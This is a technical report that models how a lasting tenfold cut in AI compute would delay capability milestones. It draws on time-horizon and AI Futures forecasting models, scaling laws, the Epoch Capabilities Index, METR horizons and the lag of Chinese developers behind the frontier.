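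In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker build a model from two equations. With some symbols renamed, they read

H = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ X^λ / A^β

H is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and X is experiment compute. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ is the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to experiment compute, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. This β is unrelated to the one in the 2024 scaling formula. If β is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort needed for the next one percent gain.

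The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so the model rules out a software-only singularity. The paper claims the model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck.

Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate. If X^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster until it catches up. If X^λ grows more slowly, progress slows down until the two match. In the long run they grow at the same rate, so

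growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

The time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rate of C and A, where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, this becomes

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This is possible only if γ was also constant, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

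### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The three researchers used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Models within a family share nearly all their methods but differ in training compute, so if γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. The researchers measured the Llama models' horizons on the tasks of METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

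A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906), over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same data, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised R² to 0.949. The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

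The paper doesn't treat this as decisive, because the test rests on two families and some of the flattening remained. The test also covers only the first equation. It supports a steady relation between training compute and horizon, but it doesn't test whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which much of the delay from a lasting cut depends on.

### Delays from slower growth

The paper applies the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a roughly similar slowdown. Under this forecast, the projected date for AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay is two years for week-long tasks and seven years for month-long tasks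 at 80 percent reliability.

Harder milestones are delayed more because they come later, so more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. The paper's dates are outdated because it extrapolates a seven-month doubling time for horizons, whereas Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at about four months. If horizons keep growing that fast, systems will pass more milestones before compute growth slows, and the delays will be shorter.

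A variant of the model in which γ falls as compute rises fits the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² = 0.972). Each doubling of the horizon then takes more compute than the last. The delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven, so a small bend in the fitted line greatly changes the forecast.

### A lasting tenfold cut in the horizon model

The paper doesn't consider a sudden cut, so the answer below is this report's own derivation from the paper's equations.

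Suppose research compute drops to a tenth of its trend level and then grows again at the old rate. It follows the old path from then on, but late by the time it takes to grow tenfold. In the long run, compute alone determines algorithmic efficiency in this model, so efficiency ends up late by the same amount, and so does the time horizon:

eventual lag in years = 1 / log₁₀ c

Here c is the yearly growth factor of research compute. The lag is 17 months at fivefold growth and 25 months at threefold growth. A 99 percent cut doubles both figures. The lag does not depend on the exponents λ, β and γ. It also does not depend on the shape of F, provided that more effective compute always means a longer horizon, so the bend that added five years to the week-long milestone would not change the lag.

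In the earlier worked case, which also had fivefold compute growth, the lag on the first day was only 10 months. The other seven months build up gradually, as developers miss improvements they would have found through the lost experiments.

How quickly the lag builds up depends on the elasticity, λ. According to the paper, the model should settle with a half-life of months. Near the long-run path, the half-life in years is ln 2 / (λ × ln c), where c is the yearly growth factor. With λ = 0.4, the half-life is 13 months for fivefold yearly growth and 19 months for threefold. A one- or two-year cut would probably end before the lag reached its full size.

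The result also depends on compute growing again right after the drop. If compute instead stays flat at a tenth of its old level, as in the cut considered here, horizon growth slows towards zero, and the lag eventually grows by nearly a year for every year the cut lasts.

Including researchers in the model changes its results only modestly. An appendix to the paper adds human labour with a weight of 0.67 and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. With the same figures, a tenfold compute cut eventually causes a lag of about 15 months if compute grows fivefold a year and 21 months if it grows threefold, which is two to four months shorter than without researchers.

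Moving compute from experiments to final training runs has a comparable effect. The paper argues that changes in this split cause little error if the split already matches the returns to experiments and final runs, meaning experiments get λ/β times as much compute as final runs. But if final runs take only a tenth of research compute, as the paper assumes for its variant with a falling γ, λ/β would have to be 9. A value near 1 seems more realistic, and with that value a developer that raised the share of final runs from 10 to 50 percent would make up for about a fifth of the long-run effect of a tenfold cut, on a logarithmic scale. Developers could make this change today and don't, so the model probably gives experiments too little weight.

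### Trained models survive a cut

The horizon model multiplies the efficiency of current methods by training compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) and the AI Futures Model do the same. This works well as long as efficiency and compute grow smoothly. It is less suited to a sudden cut, because a government that switches off chips reduces the rate of training but doesn't undo the training developers have already done.

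Suppose a developer's best model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, at an efficiency of 1. A cut lowers the developer's training rate from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP a year, and at the same time researchers find a method that doubles efficiency. There are three ways to calculate the developer's effective compute a year later.

| Treatment of past training | Calculation | Effective compute after a year |
|---|---|---|
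| The cut applies to it | 2 × 10^25 | 0.2 × 10^26 |
| It remains, and new methods improve it | 2 × (10^26 + 10^25) | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| It remains, and new methods apply only to new training | 10^26 + 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Applying the cut to past training is correct for a new model trained from scratch, which is the case that the first-day lag and the recovery time measure. But it overstates the slowdown if the developer keeps the old model and trains it further. Assuming that new methods improve past training understates the slowdown, because a method discovered in June can't improve a training run that ended in March. The developer has to do more training to benefit from the new method, and can now train at only a tenth of the old rate.

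A modified version of the AI Futures Model therefore applies new methods to new training only. In symbols,

dE/dt = A × T

where E is effective compute and T is the training rate in FLOP per year. It treats all AI training as one continuous run, so nobody ever has to start again. On this view there is no recovery time in the earlier sense, because the first training done after the cut already improves on the best existing model. The improvement is just very slow.

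In practice developers do some of both. They often add reinforcement learning to an existing model, but they can't always carry old weights over to a new architecture, and training from scratch takes much longer at a tenth of the training rate. A real cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the continuous version predicts.

### Deriving the slowdown

The growth rate of effective compute is r = A × T / E, so a tenfold cut in T immediately cuts r tenfold. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, another year of training at the old rate would have added 2.7 times the existing total, even without better methods. After the cut, a year of training adds only 27 percent of the existing total.

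The growth rate then partly recovers. Methods keep improving while E barely changes, so each new FLOP adds proportionally more. Eventually r becomes proportional to the growth rate of A.

We can find how much slower progress is at that stage by comparing two developers with flat compute, one at the full level and one at a tenth of it, when each reaches the same capability. N is the ratio of the first developer's growth rate, r, to the second's. Both have the same E, which equals A × T / r. The second developer has a tenth of the T and an r that is N times lower, so its methods must be 10/N times as efficient as the first's.

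This extra efficiency has a cost, because the developer has already used up more of the easy ideas. It has a tenth of the experiment compute, which slows its algorithmic progress by 10^λ, and its ideas are harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^β. Since r moves in proportion to the growth rate of A, the product of the two must equal N:

N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

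N takes the expected values at both extremes. If ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), N is 10^λ, the factor by which research slows. If β is extremely large, methods hardly improve, so only the training rate matters and N approaches 10.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 1.7, N is 10^(2.1/2.7), or 6.0. The developer whose compute is cut takes six times as long to get from one capability level to the next, but at any given level has methods about 1.7 times as efficient as the other developer's.

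### About six times slower

Simulations that draw the modified AI Futures Model's parameters at random from its developers' estimates give a similar result. Progress slows by a median factor of about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. This factor depends little on when the cut happens. With median parameters, it stays between 5.2 and about 6 across capability levels, and the median for a cut two years before AI fully automates coding is about 5.

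This slowdown is relative to a developer whose compute and staff stop growing. It would be larger relative to the present trend. During a two-year cut, a developer progressing six times more slowly would make as much progress as one with flat compute makes in four months, or less, because its growth rate starts out ten times lower.

The formula shows how much the slowdown depends on the two exponents.

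| Elasticity λ | N at β = 0.3 | N at β = 1 | N at β = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

The highest elasticity is a rough figure for research that AI systems do entirely on their own. For a 99 percent cut, each N is squared, so sixfold becomes 36-fold, assuming the elasticity still holds when a developer has only a hundredth of its compute.

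A β of 1.7 looks too high if the elasticity is 0.4. Under the horizon model's long-run formula, fivefold annual growth in compute would then raise efficiency only about 1.5-fold a year, which is below nearly all the measured rates. For efficiency to grow threefold a year, β would have to be about 0.6, and N would be close to 4. Growth in the number of researchers also explains part of past progress, so β could be somewhat higher than 0.6, but probably not as high as 1.7.

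The elasticity could also be higher than the surveys suggest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an equation of the same form, with a β between 0.3 and 1. Its ranges for the other exponents imply an elasticity with respect to compute of 0.52 to 0.88, which gives an N of 4.3 to 8.7. The middle of each range gives 6.5. METR calls its parameters educated guesses and drew them partly from other forecasting models, so these results check the arithmetic more than they provide independent evidence. Still, they suggest that the choice between fourfold and sixfold depends mainly on how strongly research responds to experiment compute.

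### Stopping growth without a cut

Runs of the original AI Futures Model simulate what happens if training and experiment compute merely stop growing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it takes over research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for changes in compute, staff and how much AI speeds up research.

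With parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039. That is twelve years after the stop instead of three, so progress is about four times slower. Superintelligence then takes well over five more years.

A stop at the start of 2029 causes a much shorter delay. The Automated Coder then arrives in March 2031, 2.2 years after the stop instead of 1.2. The later step to superintelligence still takes about four years, three times as long as it would have without the stop.

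The fourfold slowdown can be roughly reproduced by hand. In the model, ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute has been growing around threefold a year, and its growth would slow to twofold a year by 2030. That growth multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and growth in human labour multiplies it by a further 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in effort.

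When compute stops growing, that 70 percent disappears gradually, because researchers still have as many chips as before. Algorithmic progress averages about half the pace it would have had over the first twelve years, and eventually falls towards 30 percent. Training compute, which supplied roughly half of all progress, adds nothing more, so overall progress over those twelve years averages about a quarter of the pace it would have had.

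This delayed effect also explains why timing matters so much. A developer that stops adding compute loses only the growth that would have followed. With continued growth, the Automated Coder is three years away in 2027 and little more than one year away in 2029. A developer that stops in 2029 also keeps six to nine times as much compute as one that stops in 2027, plus the methods it found in between. Comparing the two runs is therefore close to comparing flat compute levels that differ tenfold, and they reach the Automated Coder about eight years apart.

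Forecasts for the Automated Coder have since moved earlier. In his April 2026 update, Kokotajlo changed his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. On Kokotajlo's new median, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only a year and a half before the Automated Coder. This would resemble the run with the 2029 stop, so the delay would probably be closer to one year than to nine. On Lifland's new median, the nine-year figure still roughly applies.

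The same pattern appears when compute falls. Another modeller used the AI Futures framework to simulate the leading developer losing 90 percent of its compute, together with an attack on the chip supply chain. The simulation delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but the delay shrank to six months as the loss moved closer to when training would have finished. It is unclear how much of the delay comes from the 90 percent loss alone, since damage to the supply chain also keeps compute from growing back.

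### Comparing the results

| Model and scenario | Change in compute | What stays fixed | Can AI labour replace compute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon model, OpenAI forecast | Growth slows from about 2028 | Split between training and experiments | No | Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Horizon model, tenfold cut (derived) | Drops tenfold, then grows at the old rate | Split between training and experiments | No | Lag approaches 17 months at fivefold growth, 25 at threefold |
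| AI Futures Model, continuous training | Drops tenfold, then stays flat | Split of research compute; the comparison path is also flat | In part | Progress about 6 times slower (3.5 to 8) |
| AI Futures Model, stop in 2027 | Stops growing | Level of compute at the stop | In part | Automated Coder in 2039 instead of 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, stop in 2029 | Stops growing | Level of compute at the stop | In part | Automated Coder in March 2031 instead of 2030 |

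The widest gap in the table, between a lag of 17 months and progress that is six times slower, comes mostly from whether compute grows again after the drop. In the derived case, it starts growing again immediately, so the developer stays a fixed distance behind the trend. If compute stays flat, the distance keeps growing, and the delay to a milestone depends on how far away the milestone was.

Combining the AI Futures results gives a rough estimate of that delay. If compute stops growing in 2029, the Automated Coder arrives 2.2 years later. If a tenfold cut at the same moment slows progress by a further factor of five, the wait becomes 11 years, and the Automated Coder arrives around 2040, a decade late. If compute stops growing in 2027, the same slowdown lengthens the wait from 12 years to 60. Nobody has run these cases, and the two sets of runs treat past training differently, so the figures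 are only indicative. They also assume that compute stays flat until the Automated Coder arrives, which is implausible over 60 years and does not apply to a cut that ends after two.

AI labour accounts for less of the gap. The horizon model does not include it. In the AI Futures Model it speeds up research, but more coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because experiments then become the limit. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, as well as separate limits on data.

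None of these models has been properly tested. METR points out that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a bigger shift than any delay in the table. METR's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33, but checking it against the years before 2026 probably isn't feasible either, because AI did so little of the research then.

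## How capability responds to a tenfold change in effective compute

If ability depended only on effective compute, a tenfold cut would return every measure of ability to its level when effective compute was last a tenth as large, so the first-day lag would be the same for every measure. Measures of ability are still useful for checking the 10-month estimate. Dividing the score gain from ten times the compute by the yearly rise in the best score gives the lag in years, without any estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

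### Prediction loss

Researchers understand the effect of compute best for loss, a model's error in predicting the next token. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula now called the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = L₀ + P / N^α + Q / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P and Q are constants. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited training, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss. Epoch AI uses this law in a forecasting model, with central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

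Training compute is proportional to N × D. The split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss makes N grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

After a tenfold cut, a developer would train a model 2.8 times smaller on 3.5 times less data, and the reducible loss would be 1.4 times as high (10^0.154). Epoch AI gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising both exponents by that much changes the factor to 1.5, and lowering both changes it to 1.3.

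The total loss changes much less. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a tenfold cut raises the loss to 2.13, or about 6 percent. Even this small increase may matter, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. A handful of tokens may decide whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

The scaling law in Epoch AI's forecasting model may be accurate, but deciding which loss is low enough for a given ability takes a lot of judgement. The model is based on how much text a judge would have to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. In an internal poll, the 80 percent interval for the length an AI would need to reach was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI calls another parameter, how much slower human judges are than an ideal one, "perhaps the most subjective". In this framework, the length is inversely proportional to the reducible loss,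 and loss falls so slowly with compute that the 111-fold range in length corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude of training compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but most of them are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the approach of the 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

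expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's steepness. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using training compute or release dates, so any relation between the index and compute is an empirical finding. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

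The 2025 study used a different scale, on which the same two models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. The study's average benefit from ten times the compute, 0.39 units, is therefore about 9 ECI points.

Newer index values for Meta's models give different estimates. Llama 2-70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama 2-7B and trained on the same amount of text, so it used about ten times the compute, and Epoch AI scores it 15 points higher. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 12 points for the original LLaMA models and only 8 for Llama 3.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, which is about 15 points per tenfold increase.

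The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates a pace of about 15 points a year since then.

| Source of the slope | ECI points per tenfold compute | Lag at 14 points a year | Lag at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 7 months | 6 months |
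| Ho and colleagues, average of three families | 9 | 8 months | 7 months |
| LLaMA | 12 | 10 months | 10 months |
| Llama 2 | 15 | 13 months | 12 months |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 15 | 13 months | 12 months |

A slope of 12 points per tenfold change in compute, near the middle of the table, gives a delay of about 10 months, the same as the worked case. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. If a developer that could train Astra lost nine tenths of its training compute, it could only train a model that scores roughly 154, between Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025.

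The slope also affects how much of the 14-point yearly rise comes from compute and how much from methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and ten times the compute adds 12 points, compute accounts for about 8 of the 14 points and methods for the other 6, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. With a slope of 8, that efficiency gain would have to be about elevenfold a year, and with a slope of 15 only 1.7-fold. A steeper slope therefore makes the first-day lag longer and also slows recovery, because methods have more points to make up and have been adding fewer each year.

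This split assumes that training compute grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If so, methods contributed more than calculated here, and recovery would be faster. The first-day lag would not change, because it depends only on the slope and the total yearly rise.

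A bigger problem is that the slopes come from models much weaker than the frontier. The Llama models in the table score between 96 and 129, while the frontier is now above 160. An ECI point might represent a different amount of compute at that level, since the spacing of the scale depends partly on the curve Epoch AI chose to fit. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement near the frontier because compute data are much scarcer for closed models, as noted in a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

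### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50 percent.

Using the slope of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models, a tenfold change in effective compute changes the horizon by a factor of 2.8, or 1.5 doublings. The lag is therefore 1.5 times the horizon's doubling time.

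| Doubling time | Period | Lag from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019–2025 | 10.5 months |
| 4 months | Recent estimates, 2026 | 6 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, METR's January 2026 table | 4.4 months |

The seven-month doubling time is too long for the current pace. METR's 89 days, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), may be too short, because METR revised its modelling in March and lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate of about four months seems the best current figure, and it gives a lag of 6 months.

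METR can't say much about the pace since early 2026. Its estimates were 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, it could only give "at least 16 hours". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are that long. The task length at which a very capable model would start to fail half the time is beyond most of the data, so a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

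The slope may also be too low. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scale and the logarithm of the horizon, and the line explained 85 percent of the variation. Combined with their average slope across three Llama families, it implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon 4.2 times as long. That is 2.1 doublings, or about 8 months at the current pace. With the slope from Llama 3.1 alone, the factor is 2.8, the same as in the direct test, which also relied on Llama 3.1.

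*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a still higher figure by plotting METR's horizons directly against training compute. The fit is loose (R² = 0.73), and the factor falls to 3.2 when the fit includes only four GPT models. Newer models in the plot have both more compute and better methods, so fivefold is better read as an upper limit on the effect of compute alone. Even a fivefold effect would mean a lag of only 9 months if task length doubles every four months.

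### Why recent progress looks faster

With a slope of 0.454, a seven-month doubling time implies that effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, close to the 15-fold in the worked case. A four-month doubling time implies about 100-fold growth a year, and an 89-day doubling time implies about 500-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, methods would have to improve 20-fold a year in the four-month case and 100-fold in the 89-day case, both far above the usual estimates of frontier progress.

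One explanation is that methods improved much faster after 2024, at least for the long software tasks that METR uses. Effective compute would then take less time to grow tenfold than before, and the 6-month lag would be right. Another is that reasoning models changed how the horizon depends on compute, so that ten times the compute now multiplies the horizon by more than 2.8. A tenfold cut would then set the horizon back by more doublings, and the lag could still be about 10 months even though horizons double every four months.

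The same ambiguity affects the ECI, which rose only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When the index came out, Epoch AI observed that a 5-point gain roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double in a little over four months, so the two measures are consistent on the recent pace. But both rely heavily on tasks with easily checked answers, and developers may have made faster progress on those than on other work. If so, the lag for other work would be longer than estimates from either measure.

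### Abilities in human terms

ECI points and doublings give little sense of how much weaker a model would be after a cut. Redwood Research guesses that ten times the effective compute is worth a bit more than one standard deviation of human ability within a profession, with "huge error bars". Part of its evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, did 1.2 standard deviations better on the law school admission test but only 0.5 better on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. Redwood gets 2 to 6 standard deviations when it extrapolates from human brain size and IQ, but that comparison is much less direct.

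In a profession of two million people, someone five standard deviations above the median would be about the best in the field, and someone four above would rank around 60th. If Redwood's guess is right, a tenfold cut would therefore lower a system from the level of the best researcher to roughly that of the 60th best. This could matter a great deal for discoveries that only a few people can make, but very little for routine work.

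### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Individual abilities can appear suddenly even when average performance improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. For example, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP could hardly add three-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

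Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if every one is right. If a model gets each token right 50 percent of the time, it almost never gets the whole answer right. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

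The reply makes a convincing case that researchers can predict the rise by tracking the accuracy of each token, but it is less reassuring about danger. If a cyberattack requires twenty correct steps, an attacker gains little by completing nineteen, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the appropriate measure. If errors in different steps are independent, a model that is 95 percent reliable on each step completes the attack 36 percent of the time, and one that is 90 percent reliable completes it 12 percent of the time.

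Scores on some benchmarks still show a threshold when plotted against training compute. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did about as well as guessing, or worse, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. Some of the weak models failed because they couldn't interpret the question format, so part of the threshold has nothing to do with science. Newer models also beat older ones trained with the same compute, so the threshold isn't a fixed amount of FLOP.

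A single capability number gives useful but far from exact predictions of scores on individual benchmarks. The predictions by Ho and colleagues explained an average of 71 percent of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for those with more than 40. Their method overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to predict METR's time horizons, the median benchmark explained 62 percent of the variation, while SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing their average would.

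### What a smooth average can hide

Even on a scale where capability changes smoothly, the same cut can affect scores on two benchmarks very differently. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A model that falls 12 points, from 152 to 140, drops from 63 to 39 percent on WeirdML and from 80 to 25 percent on ARC-AGI. If an ability were useful only above a score of 50 percent, the model would lose the abilities measured by both benchmarks. If the threshold were 30 percent, it would lose only the ability measured by ARC-AGI.

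A model's score also depends on how hard the problems are. According to Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 gets 78 percent on a mock mathematics competition exam and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. Averaging the two scores would make the model look middling at mathematics, although it is good at one kind of problem and poor at the other.

Where a threshold lies relative to the best existing model can change the delay even more. In the worked case, the average ability of new models is 10 months behind the trend on the first day, and methods still improve threefold a year. An example is two dangerous abilities that each appear at a definite level of effective compute.

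The best model from before the cut has already narrowly passed the threshold for one of these abilities. A new model trained after the cut would lack the ability, but anyone who can still run the old model has it, so the delay is zero.

The other ability needs 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 26 percent) more effective compute than the old best model had. Without the cut, developers would have reached it in one month. With the cut, methods have to make up 1.1 orders of magnitude, which takes 28 months, so it arrives 27 months late. If the cut also slows research 2.5-fold, it arrives more than five and a half years late. Although the average lag is 10 months, a small difference in thresholds means that one ability is not delayed and the other is delayed by years.

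An index can hide such thresholds because it combines many tasks. If a hundred tasks each had an abrupt threshold, but the thresholds were evenly spaced in effective compute, the average score would rise in small, regular steps, and nobody could tell from it which task would reach its threshold next.

Abilities can also depend on different inputs. A cut in training compute might hardly delay an ability that a developer can add to an existing model with a small amount of specialised data. But if an ability only appears in very large models, better methods may not bring it back while runs remain small. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can score several points higher in one field than it does overall. Five points take about four months at the recent pace, so even a field-specific average can give a noticeably different date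 from the general index.

### Developers with less compute

Some developers already work with much less compute than the leaders, so their lag is a rough test of these estimates. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI data to compare each of five Chinese models with the first model anywhere that scored at least as high. Each of the five had the highest score of any Chinese model when it came out.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First model at that level | Lag |
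|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Twelve Chinese models set such a record between January 2025 and August 2026. Their lags range from one to eight months, with a median of about five. A single model's score is typically uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way, equivalent to about two months of progress, so the differences between rows mean little.

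The compute gap is harder to estimate. A commenter on MIRI's catch-up study cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and another puts GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be a fiftyfold difference, for which the worked case predicts a lag of 17 months. The fair comparison is with o3 or GPT-5, whose compute is unknown. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the real gap may be smaller. But even a tenfold gap should produce a lag of 10 months, twice what the index shows.

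Part of the difference may come from how the lag is measured. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their real lag could be longer than the measured one. Leading developers may also keep a finished model to themselves for some time before releasing it. On the other hand, a lag can reflect years of having fewer chips for experiments as well as smaller final training runs, which would make it longer than the lag on the first day after a sudden cut.

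Copying probably matters most. Developers that are behind can learn from the leaders' models and published methods, so they benefit from the leaders' compute.

A worldwide cut would remove much of this help. Developers could still copy the best models from before the cut, but they would have to make further advances themselves with a tenth of the compute. The five-month lag of Chinese developers therefore understates how far a worldwide cut would set back the frontier.

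## Changes in the scaling relation

The conversion has so far assumed that every factor of ten in training compute is worth the same. If returns to compute weaken, the last factor of ten bought less capability than earlier ones, and losing it costs less. Let w be what that last factor was worth, in orders of magnitude of effective compute at the old rate of return. The first-day lag becomes

lag in years = w / (w × log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

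where c and a are still the yearly growth factors of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The lower w is there because weaker returns also slow the trend. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, the lag falls from 10 months at w = 1 to 7 months at w = 0.5, and recovery takes 13 months instead of 25.

### Too little new text

A training run needs roughly three times as much text to make the best use of ten times the compute. Mixture-of-experts models need more text than ordinary transformers. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements in which they used about three times as much text per active parameter as ordinary transformers when one parameter in eight was active, and six times as much when one in 32 was. It estimates that a 2026 run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP with the sparser design would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Two of the largest datasets that developers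 had disclosed by 2025 contained 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In tests by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, five passes over a text were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and up to about fifteen passes were still somewhat useful. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, half of what the large run needs. After a tenfold cut in compute, the run would need only about 126 trillion, or a little over three passes, so it would no longer be short of text.

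A reader of the forecast doubted that five passes would work so well at this scale. Muennighoff's datasets had less than a trillion tokens, and a much larger dataset may already contain the same facts many times in different words.

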